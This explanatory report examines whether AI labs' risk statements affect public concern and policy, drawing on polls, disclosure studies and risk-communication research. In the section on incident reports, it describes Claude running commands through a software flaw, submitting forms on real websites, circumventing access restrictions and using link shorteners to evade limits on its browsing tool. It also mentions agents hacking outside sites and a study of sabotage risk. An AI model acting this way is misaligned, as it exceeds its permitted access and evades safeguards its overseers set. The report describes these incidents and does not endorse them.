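# Do AI companies' public statements about risk shape public understanding and policy attention?

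## What do AI companies say about risk, and what would count as an effect?

An AI lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. More than most manufacturers, AI labs talk publicly about the harm their own products could do. The harms they name range from a chatbot inventing a quotation to existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Whether these statements have any effect is an empirical question. People may learn from them or worry more, and governments may take up a subject they would otherwise have ignored. Most of the statements may also go unnoticed, with voters and legislators responding to events, prices and jobs instead.

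Risk communication is the exchange of information about a hazard between those who know about it and those it may harm. The term also refers to the field that studies this exchange. The US National Academy of Sciences defines risk communication as an "interactive process of exchange of information and opinion", according to *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. The review lists four functions: to foster understanding, to change behaviour, to build trust in the institutions that handle a risk, and to let people take part in decisions about it. One message rarely does all four. For example, a lab may tell users to check a chatbot's answers in order to change their behaviour, and publish a hundred pages of test results to build understanding and perhaps trust.

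Most of the research in that review concerns regulators who protect citizens or doctors who advise patients, and an AI lab is neither. The review also reproduces a scheme that Palmlund drew up for climate change. It separates "risk generators", whose activity produces a hazard, from "risk informers", such as journalists, who tell others about it, but an AI lab is both.

### The channels

Executives' statements reach the widest audience. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, said that the leading American models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release. They did so in essays, social media posts and speeches to the United Nations, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Ortutay (2026) reported a month later, in *Risks spelled out for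 Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, that Amodei had warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents (programs that act on their own) that could take over the entire internet. These statements are intended for voters, journalists and governments. Testimony before a legislature belongs to the same channel, except that legislators ask the questions.

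System cards have a much narrower readership. A system card is the document a lab publishes with a model, reporting its tests, known failures and safeguards. Anthropic's (2025) card for Claude Opus 4.5 is typical, and the company's revisions of December 5, 2025 suggest who reads it. Anthropic corrected a figure caption, linked to a code repository and added a paragraph clarifying that it had again avoided training on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such details matter to outside researchers and the technical staff of regulators and large customers, but probably not to many ordinary users.

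Labs publish safety frameworks alongside the cards. A framework is a standing policy in which a lab commits to particular tests and safeguards as its models grow more capable. Under its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The wider public learns of such documents second-hand, if at all. In February 2026 Anthropic released a report on the risk of sabotage by its own models and judged that risk low but not negligible. Axios covered the report under the headline *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). Any effect on people who saw only the headline is partly due to Axios' editing.

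Incident reports describe things that have already gone wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic had briefed the White House and notified each agency, so the public post was only part of its communication about the incidents.

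Investors get a fuller account, because US law requires a company to disclose its risks before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic's prospectus became public on October 26, 2026. In it, the company wrote that advanced AI without appropriate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and conceded that its own safeguards were incomplete and that people had already circumvented them (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page prospectus, compared with 38 in SpaceX's, which has more than 250 pages.

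The length of a company's risk section is a poor measure of alarm. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives word counts of 69,800 for Anthropic's section and 15,600 for Meta's, but the second-longest, at 50,400, was from Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company that is not generally seen as a threat to humanity. Lawyers write these sections partly to protect the company from future shareholder lawsuits.

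AI companies state risks most plainly to users, in notices inside their products and on help pages. On its help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, OpenAI explains that the model can fabricate quotes, studies and citations while sounding confident, and advises users to "Use ChatGPT as a first draft, not a final source." Users have to look for that page. In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison proposed showing a warning when a user makes a risky request. In one of his mock-ups, a user asks for court cases to cite in a legal brief, and a notice appears above the answer explaining that ChatGPT is very likely to invent realistic cases.

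### What could change

"Effect" can mean at least six things, and people often argue about AI warnings because they mean different things by the word.

| Outcome | Meaning | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | People connect AI with a given risk without prompting | Open-ended survey questions |
| Concern | How worried people say they are when a pollster asks | Survey questions with fixed answers |
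| Understanding | People hold accurate beliefs about the risk | Factual questions, or tasks in which people must spot an error |
| Salience | How highly people rank AI against other issues | Ranked lists of issues |
| Policy attention | The time and space governments give the subject | Counts of hearings, bills, speeches and inquiries |
| Law | Binding rules | Statutes and regulations that have passed |

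Someone who reads an executive's warning about extinction may start telling pollsters that AI worries them. Their concern has risen, but if they still vote on the cost of living, the salience of AI has not. They may also still cite a court case that a chatbot invented, because a warning about extinction doesn't teach people to check citations.

Real figures follow this pattern. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between May 29 and June 3, 2026. In it, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% placed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely and did not place AI in their top two, so roughly nine in ten of those who expected extinction ranked two other issues higher.

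An issue can gain importance among voters and still rank low. In the spring of 2026, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in a survey of American voters, but it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other topic, as Gizmodo reported. A commentary in Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026) cited the same rank as a sign that Americans outside the technology world "really don't care about AI yet". Both readings are accurate, but an effect is a change, so a low rank alone cannot rule one out. AI had still not reached the top by late October, when the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities, according to Saad (2026) in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, an article for the polling company Gallup.

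Of the possible outcomes, polls measure understanding least often, and worrying about AI is not the same as understanding it. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that the more conversational a chatbot was, the more likely users were to trust it, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People who are uneasy about AI in general may still trust a wrong answer from a friendly chatbot.

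An issue can receive policy attention without leading to new law. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) reports that state legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety by August 2026. That is a great deal of attention, but bills are easy to introduce and many never pass. The commentary in Marginal Revolution offers social media as the precedent, citing ten years of negative opinion and "no meaningful political action". This goes too far, since legislators did pursue age checks, content restrictions and outright bans for social media, which Ambrose considers ineffective, but concern still ran ahead of law for a decade.

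### Why cause is hard to establish

Company warnings about AI risk almost always coincide with other events that could affect public concern. When Amodei and Altman issued warnings in September 2026, a midterm campaign was under way and both their companies were preparing to go public. An Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, had just publicly resigned and called for a pause in development. In the preceding months, AI agents from leading labs had hacked into outside websites. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the labs had also signed a joint letter on "pacing" the technology while they were disclosing incidents and pausing some training. Someone who grew more worried that month could have been reacting to the warnings, to any of these other events, or to press coverage that combined them.

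Worry about jobs is a rival, slower-acting explanation for public concern about AI. Saad (2026) reported for Gallup, in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, that the share of American workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven percentage points in a year, to 27%. Many of them would presumably tell a pollster that AI concerns them whatever executives had said about extinction. But executives have also warned about jobs, so the two causes cannot be cleanly separated.

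The effect of a company's statement is even harder to isolate when the statement reports an incident, because people learn of the event and the company's account of it together. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) links the October disclosures to a White House directive telling AI firms to secure their systems. It is unclear whether the White House was responding to Claude's actions or to Anthropic's decision to report them. If a journalist had uncovered the same facts, the directive might have come sooner, been harsher, or never come at all, and there is no way to observe which would have happened.

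AI companies also choose when to warn about risk. If a company speaks up because the public is already uneasy, a researcher who sees warnings and unease rise together may wrongly conclude that the warnings caused the unease. "People want to know AI is being developed safely," OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Associated Press in September, which sounds like a company responding to public demand. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had been calling for regulation for several years. If so, the timing of any single Anthropic warning matters less, but a steady message is no easier to study because researchers have no quiet period to compare it with.

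### Three kinds of evidence

Randomised experiments address the causal problem most directly. Researchers randomly assign people to read either a warning or something unrelated, then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment should make the two groups alike in politics, job worries and news habits, so any difference in their answers beyond sampling error comes from the message. If 50% of 1,000 people who read a warning call AI a serious danger, compared with 44% of 1,000 who read about gardening, the estimated effect is six percentage points, with a margin of error of a little over four points either way. Such an experiment doesn't show whether people would notice the warning in ordinary life, where they might scroll past it or hear a rival dismiss it an hour later. Most experiments also measure answers within minutes, so they don't show whether the effect lasts. Researchers also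 can't use this method to measure how Dario Amodei has influenced Congress as a whole, because they can't randomly assign his presence or absence.

Repeated surveys, and counts of news stories or hearings over time, measure what happened outside the laboratory. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. The figures don't show how much of that 15-point rise is due to executives, employers, films or people's own experience with chatbots. The survey dates do rule out some explanations, such as the warnings of September 2026, because Pew interviewed people from June 22 to 28 of that year.

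Exposure to warnings cannot fully explain changes in public concern about AI. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rises from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives goes from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same years of warnings, so either the warnings persuaded only liberals, or something else, such as signals from party leaders, explains much of the change.

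Tobacco and pharmaceutical companies have been disclosing or concealing risks for decades, a much longer record than AI companies have. Historians can compare what a company knew, based on its internal documents, with what it told customers and what happened to their health. This makes these industries the best place to look for the long-run consequences of silence about risk. Applying the findings to AI relies on an analogy, which is weaker wherever the cases differ. For example, an update can change how dangerous a chatbot is, while the danger of cigarettes stayed much the same from year to year.

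### When silence counts as a failure

Much of what labs say about risk concerns the future, but deployment risks arise when a system is in use, such as when a chatbot gives wrong medical advice or harms a vulnerable user. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained to the Associated Press in September 2026 that talk of existential risk was once again pushing aside "safety-critical risks that exist today", and gave military uses of AI as an example. Attention to one risk may not always reduce attention to another, but a lab may still say a lot about one danger and little about another.

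A company under-communicates a risk when it tells the people affected less than it knows and less than they need to judge the risk. This excludes a lab that never ran the relevant test, which is a failure of testing, and a lab that leaves out something everyone already knows. The ethical basis for the standard is that companies know more about the risk than the public does. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* holds that those who speak about risk from a position of expertise or power owe the affected public a degree of care, and it advises communicators to consider what an audience already knows and is able to do. This is a moral standard, and a court applying product-liability law might draw the line elsewhere.

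Silence is a failure, then, when a lab has good evidence of a risk, the people exposed to it do not know about it, knowing would help them decide or protect themselves, and the lab has not put the information where they are likely to see it. The last condition is the hardest to meet. In August 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called the product a "second opinion" and promised that OpenAI would keep advising users to double-check its answers. Free Press Journal, which reported the interview, put the GPT-5 model's error rate at about 10%. OpenAI's help page includes the advice to check answers but no error rate. A user deciding whether to rely on an answer about a drug dose would want that rate, or preferably the rate for questions about drug doses. By this standard, a figure in a news interview or on page 80 of a system card does not meet the lab's duty to that user, though it may well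 meet its duty to a regulator.

The standard does not require a lab to publish everything. Anthropic left the names of the affected organisations out of its October report, partly at their request and partly because the details would have exposed weaknesses in their systems. It did notify each government agency involved, as the agencies were the ones able to fix the weaknesses.

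## Which risks do the companies disclose, and which do they leave out?

AI companies cannot report risks they have never looked for, so what they disclose depends partly on what they study. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Each paper had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. The researchers classed 1,178 of the papers as research on safety or reliability.

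### What the labs study

Strauss and colleagues first kept only papers whose title or abstract contained a word such as "safety", "bias" or "evaluation", which roughly halved the collection. They then used a language model to check whether each remaining paper was really about safety or reliability, and rejected most of them. Next, they used a language model to sort the surviving papers by title and abstract into eight categories, including alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend), testing and evaluation, ethics and bias, and risks after deployment. They split the credit for joint work, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

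One study found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, most of which concerns models before release. Testing can also cover products in use, but by the researchers' rough estimate, only 15% to 35% of the testing papers did so in any depth. Most of the research on ethics and bias in the study came from universities.

The paper's separate keyword search found that only 4% of company papers, 67 out of 1,527, dealt with high-stakes uses and risks such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, factual errors and copyright. The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative-AI papers after the credit-splitting, including those on making models faster or more capable, and not of their safety research alone.

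The gap between company and university research varied by topic. Companies published 24 papers on factual and coding errors, nearly as many as the universities' 28. They published nine on medical settings and eight on misinformation, while universities published 53 on each. Only six company papers concerned behavioural risks such as persuasion and flattery, and none of those examined addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

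Keyword searches miss relevant papers and include irrelevant ones. The medical terms included "hospital" and "clinician", so the search could miss a paper about people diagnosing themselves at home with a chatbot. It would also count a paper on forecasting share prices as one about finance. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones counted as safety research. The 4% figure is therefore only a rough indication that the share is small.

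The share was small at the universities too, at 6%. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk for the companies' choices, but commercial incentives are a weaker explanation for the universities. Access to data probably matters more there, because the companies hold the logs of how people use their products, and outside researchers mostly have to work from press reports, public tests and a few released collections of chats. Companies also devoted 16% of their papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12% at the universities.

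A count of research papers is indirect evidence of what labs tell the public, because researchers write papers for other researchers. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards. The number of papers a lab publishes on medical errors doesn't show whether it warns patients about them, for example with a notice above every medical answer. The count does indicate how much outsiders could have learned from the labs' open research, but it doesn't show whether a lab that published nothing on a risk never studied it or kept the results private.

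### What large companies acknowledge

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined what 200 of the world's largest listed companies had said publicly about AI risk. They took the 100 largest by market value and a random 100 from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They gathered 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and checked them against a list of 24 AI risks compiled at MIT. A language model coded the relevant passages, and people reviewed the classification for each company and risk.

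A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised anywhere in these documents that the risk existed or was relevant, whether or not it described a response. Even by this lenient test, 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 companies acknowledged none, plus or minus about eight percentage points.

Companies that disclosed risks tended to disclose the same ones. Among the largest 100, 41% acknowledged discrimination, 35% weapons and cyberattacks, 29% fraud and scams, 26% loss of privacy, 25% the devaluation of human creativity and 16% false information. Only 6% mentioned people relying too heavily on AI or using it unsafely, 3% inequality and unemployment, and 2% misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against the goals of their designers or users. None mentioned the concentration of power among those who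 control AI.

Saeri and colleagues compared these shares with 272 experts' judgements of how much harm each risk could do by 2030. They found no relationship between how severe experts considered a risk and how many companies acknowledged it. This is partly because companies write annual reports for shareholders, so they list what could cost the company money. A mining firm, for example, has little reason to tell its investors about the global balance of power. That explains less about the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, because misalignment is much more clearly relevant to their business. Of these companies, 85% acknowledged discrimination, but only two (15%) acknowledged misalignment.

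Saeri and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot distinguish a company that manages its AI risks well but does not discuss them from one that does not manage them at all. A careful company that stays silent therefore gets no credit for its care, while one that speaks up may attract criticism that its silent competitors avoid. Of the largest 100 companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risk, but they rarely said which risk it addressed. Only 68 acknowledged any AI risk, so at least three reported a measure without acknowledging a risk.

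Saeri and colleagues sampled 13 publicly traded developers, such as Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. The sample excludes OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which were not publicly traded at the time. This is a large gap for this report's purposes, because the missing companies' documents can be quite different. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, refers to existential risk.

### What the labs publish about their models

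The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they make public about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build products. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and 36 concern its distribution, use and effects. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, and companies could contest the results.

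The average score was about 41 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, so the industry appears to have lost most of the gain it had made between those years. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31.

Several changes in method make the fall hard to interpret. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, and some became stricter. A developer could once earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do, but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Four companies were new to the index, and all scored below average. Companies were also less willing to submit reports, with 74% of those approached agreeing in 2024 and 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency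 Index* (2025), the project's own summary page. This matters because companies can release new information in their reports. When the index team had to compile the report itself, as it did for Anthropic, scores averaged about half as high, though companies that decline to take part may be more secretive to begin with.

Some of the decline is real. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years scored lower in the second, and some companies stopped publishing information they had published before. OpenAI no longer disclosed its computing provider, and its card for o3 said much less about how reviewers and automated systems enforce its usage rules than its card for the earlier GPT-4 had. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. Google published a model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its commitments, according to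 Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). These cases establish that some companies became more secretive, but they don't show how many of the 17 lost points reflect that.

The scores vary more by subject than the totals suggest. The table uses figures from Wan and colleagues to show the share of indicators that three of the leading labs satisfied in each of six areas, along with the average for all 13 companies.

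| Area | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | 100% | 80% | 60% | 69% |
| Monitoring after release | 57% | 43% | 71% | 43% |
| Capabilities | 25% | 25% | 25% | 40% |
| Risks | 60% | 20% | 60% | 32% |
| Impact | 29% | 29% | 14% | 29% |
| Usage data | 60% | 0% | 20% | 25% |

Across the industry, companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests, but only four published risk tests when they released the model. Anthropic and OpenAI were two of the four, and both scored higher on risks than on capabilities. Each area has only four to seven indicators, so a single answer can change a score by 14 to 25 points. Still, the common complaint that labs advertise capabilities and hide risks fits Google and Meta better than it fits Anthropic and OpenAI, at least in formal documents.

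Use and impact after release are among the areas companies disclose least about, along with training data and computing power. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model. The impact indicators cover which products use a model, how many users those products have, which governments buy the model and whether the developer has assessed its benefits, but none covers how often the model harms anyone. The monitoring indicators come closer because they cover the reporting of security incidents and misuse, but a company could do well on them without telling users how often its model gives dangerous medical advice.

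More recent evidence suggests that companies have made progress in disclosing how AI is used, but much less in disclosing its harms. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see what 13 organisations had made public. The nonprofit, which several large technology companies helped to found, concluded that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs. The prevalence of harms and serious incidents remains unknown. Developers report child sexual abuse material that users upload or generate, for example, but the public cannot tell how common most other kinds of misuse are. Developers also put more effort into collecting feedback about security flaws than about wider safety problems.

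Independent researchers report some of the risks that developers leave out. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared how 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources, most of them independent, covered seven kinds of social impact, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers' reporting was sparse, and it was declining for bias and environmental impact. Independent researchers covered bias and harmful content more widely and more rigorously. Specialists may therefore still know about a risk that a lab leaves out. But only the developer can say with authority where its training data came from or under what conditions people screened it.

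### Who the documents are for

Critics argue that labs write about risk mainly for regulators, investors and business partners, and seldom to prepare the general public. On this view, even a long system card or a candid incident report can be written to satisfy the people who have power over the company, while leaving everyone else no better informed.

In the transparency index, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored on average more than twice as high as the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers take on some of a model's risks when they build products with it, so they ask for evidence that ordinary users could not easily use. In interviews with Reuel and colleagues, developers similarly described giving social-impact disclosures low priority unless these help to sell the product or comply with a rule.

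System cards are also of limited use even to specialists. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods. Readers with no technical training can learn even less from them. Earlier editions of the transparency index checked whether a lay reader could understand a developer's description of risks, but the risk indicators in the 2025 edition cover only whether the information is available.

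Ordinary users are most likely to see the terms of use and the acceptable use policy, because they have to accept them. Companies also publish these documents more reliably than most others. All 13 companies in the index disclosed their terms and listed permitted and prohibited uses. These documents mostly cover what users must not do with the product, rather than how it might harm them.

Some information never becomes public. California, for example, requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, but they confidentially file their quarterly reports on catastrophic risk from internal AI use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers publish redacted versions of those reports. According to Partnership on AI, both voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information to private channels.

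Writing for experts is reasonable for some risks. Few people could judge a test of whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and fewer could act on the result, but a regulator or an independent laboratory can act for them. Deployment risks are different because the user is often the only person who can prevent the harm.

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) presents a clearer format, a card that states in plain language what an AI system is for, its benefits, its risks, the measures against them and where to report a problem. The people who tested it included members of the public, developers and compliance experts. Some of the labs' existing documents are also exceptions to the critics' description. Anthropic has published findings from a million consumer conversations, and Wan and colleagues credit OpenAI with disclosing significantly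 more than Anthropic about its products' effects on mental health. However, OpenAI did so in an addendum to a system card, which few distressed users are likely to find.

One of the labs' two main defences is that they already say more about AI risk than other industries do. *Unmitigated?* gives this some support. Large companies that develop general-purpose AI acknowledged 8.1 of the 24 risks on average, compared with 3.0 for companies that deploy AI in their products or operations. But a company that builds AI has more AI risks to acknowledge than a supermarket that uses it. It would be fairer to compare what AI labs say about AI with what drug companies say about drugs, and there the labs look less forthcoming. Strauss and colleagues observed in 2025 that drug, car and aircraft manufacturers face independent testing and mandatory disclosure, which had no equivalent in AI development at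 the time. Some states have since introduced disclosure requirements.

The second defence is that detail can help attackers and competitors. Google told the index team that exact figures for computing power, combined with other information, could help "bad actors" work out how it builds its models. It also said that someone might tamper with its training data if it revealed the sources. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic said that the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected the company's competitive position.

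Security is a good reason to withhold some information, such as instructions for getting past a safeguard, but it justifies less secrecy than the labs sometimes imply. Google and Anthropic both disclosed enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn a point on that indicator, and Wan and colleagues believe that this level of detail weakens security little or not at all. Similarly, Saeri and colleagues point out that a company can state that its AI systems are vulnerable to attack without describing its defences. Publishing a model's error rate on questions about drug doses would also do little to help a hacker.

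Fear of lawsuits may explain more of the silence about harm to users. Wan and colleagues suggest that publishing capability test results helps sell a model, while publishing risk results could expose the company to legal claims from people it has harmed. Strauss and colleagues think there is a similar legal risk in releasing usage logs, which can contain evidence of bias, privacy leaks or manipulation. If they are right, labs have more reason to be guarded about deployment risks than about human extinction, since people harmed by a product today can sue.

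## How do people respond to messages about risk, and about AI risk in particular?

AI labs may find it safer to discuss human extinction than a chatbot's error rate on questions about drug doses. If so, much of what the public hears from them concerns a danger that is vast, unfamiliar and hard for any one person to affect. Psychologists have studied reactions to such dangers since the 1970s, mostly in research on nuclear power, chemicals and disease. Their findings suggest which AI warnings people are likely to fear, understand and act on. Since 2024, several groups have also run experiments on AI warnings.

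### Dread and unfamiliarity

People judge a hazard by more than the number of deaths it causes. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as newness, controllability and potential for catastrophe. Many of these ratings were correlated, so Slovic's group could reduce most of them to two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly and unfair in whom they harm. Unfamiliarity is high for hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood by science and slow to cause harm. Nuclear power scored high on both dimensions.

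The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Experts' judgements followed expected deaths much more closely than the public's did. When Slovic's group asked people to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk, college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, both put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth.

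Loss of control of AI has almost every quality on both lists, so Slovic's work predicts that a lab's warning about it will make AI seem riskier and increase support for regulation. Users encounter deployment risks far more often, but a warning that chatbots invent court cases, for example, should have much less effect because such mistakes are familiar, rarely fatal and seemingly within the user's control.

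Slovic found correlations between the qualities of hazards and people's opinions of them, but these don't show how reading a particular warning affects someone. People can also dread something but give it little thought, like the voters who expected extinction but ranked other issues above AI.

### What people already believe

Readers can misunderstand an accurate warning. Baruch Fischhoff, Granger Morgan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the mental-models approach, described in *Risk Communication* (2002), to find misunderstandings before anyone writes the message. It starts from people's mental models, or how they already think a hazard works.

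Researchers first diagram how experts understand the hazard, including what causes it, how people come into contact with it and where someone could intervene. They then interview a small number of lay people, using open-ended questions that let them raise their own beliefs in their own words. They give a questionnaire to a larger group to measure how common each belief is. They draft a message only after this, concentrating on the gaps and errors that would lead people to a bad decision, and test it on readers before releasing it.

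Their work on radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, shows why the interviews matter. Radon decays within days or weeks, so a homeowner can solve the problem by keeping new gas out or venting it. But some people believed that it contaminates a house permanently, as long-lived nuclear waste would. Someone who believed this could read a brochure full of correct facts about radon and lung cancer and still decide not to test the house, because a bad result would seem to mean the house was ruined.

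AI users may have equally serious misunderstandings. A user who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database might take a warning that it can make mistakes to mean that some entries are out of date. That user might then check whether a court case is recent but not whether it exists. A more useful warning would explain that the chatbot generates false citations in the same way as real ones, so the two look alike. To learn that users need this explanation, a lab would have to ask them how they think the product works.

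Users may also accept a warning but assume it applies to somebody else. The focus groups in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) were unmoved by the argument that AI makes people dumber, because those who used AI didn't think this was happening to them. They worried much more about its effect on children.

The mental-models approach works best when the writer knows which decision the reader faces. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* gives "inform people about AI risk" as an example of a goal that is too vague, because it doesn't specify an audience or what that audience could do. The approach also requires experts to broadly agree on how the hazard works. They do for radon, and probably for citations invented by AI, but they disagree about how AI could cause human extinction. A lab warning about extinction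 would therefore have no settled expert diagram to compare with the public's beliefs.

### Fear, and something to do about it

Fear makes people act mainly when they can see an action worth taking. Kim Witte, a communication researcher, built this idea into the extended parallel process model in 1992. According to Witte, people who meet a frightening message first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor or unlikely, they ignore the message. Otherwise, they consider whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. People who believe both act to reduce the danger, for example by quitting smoking. Those who doubt either try to reduce their fear instead, by denying the problem, avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them.

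*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis of 248 samples with 27,372 participants in total, tested this and other theories. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who saw one scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was roughly twice as large when the message also told people that they could do something effective. It was larger for one-time actions, such as getting a vaccination, than for repeated ones.

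Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. This counts against the prediction in Witte's model that a threat without a remedy makes people defensive. On this evidence, a frightening message that offers no remedy is usually less effective than one that does, but not counterproductive.

Executives who warn about extinction describe the most severe threat possible but usually don't tell ordinary readers what they can do about it. The fear-appeal research predicts that such warnings will raise concern and change little else. Amodei and Altman did propose a remedy, independent testing, but it was for governments to carry out. A warning should be more effective if it also gives the public one step to take, such as contacting a legislator about a particular bill, provided people believe the step would help.

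Users can respond to a notice inside a product by checking citations, which is easy and effective. But they must do it repeatedly, and few people are frightened by an invented quotation. A notice might work better if it appeared only when the stakes were high, as Willison proposed.

Most research on fear appeals concerns health, where people can protect themselves. Climate change is a closer parallel to catastrophic AI risk, because no individual can prevent either. The psychologist Madalina Vlasceanu told Stanford University (2026) that believing that proposed solutions work is one of the strongest drivers of climate action. A lab that describes AI as both catastrophic and unstoppable may therefore discourage the collective response it is asking for.

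### Admitting uncertainty

AI labs are unsure about many of the risks they describe, and they might fear that admitting this would reduce public trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty has this effect, using official statistics. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. One group saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

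The researchers pooled four such experiments, with 4,249 participants. Giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and had no measurable effect on trust in the people who produced it. The vaguer verbal statement lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.21. Calling a figure "estimated" didn't lower trust, but only because readers didn't notice that the word signalled uncertainty.

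The result for ranges also held outside the laboratory. Van der Bles and colleagues worked with BBC News to randomly vary a live article about British unemployment, and surveyed 1,531 of its readers. Those who saw a range of 3.7% to 4.1% around the headline rate of 3.9% thought the figure was less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians about as much as other readers did. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 participants. A range may have made people trust the number slightly less, but it did not affect their trust in the source.

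Averages can hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a re-analysis of earlier studies on environmental health, which found that 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

These experiments suggest that a lab could give a range with a chatbot's error rate, such as 10% with a range of 8% to 12%, without losing much trust. They also suggest that it should avoid vague wording such as "may sometimes be inaccurate". But readers may need help interpreting the range. When van der Bles and colleagues doubled or halved the width of the range they showed people, it barely changed how uncertain people thought the figure was.

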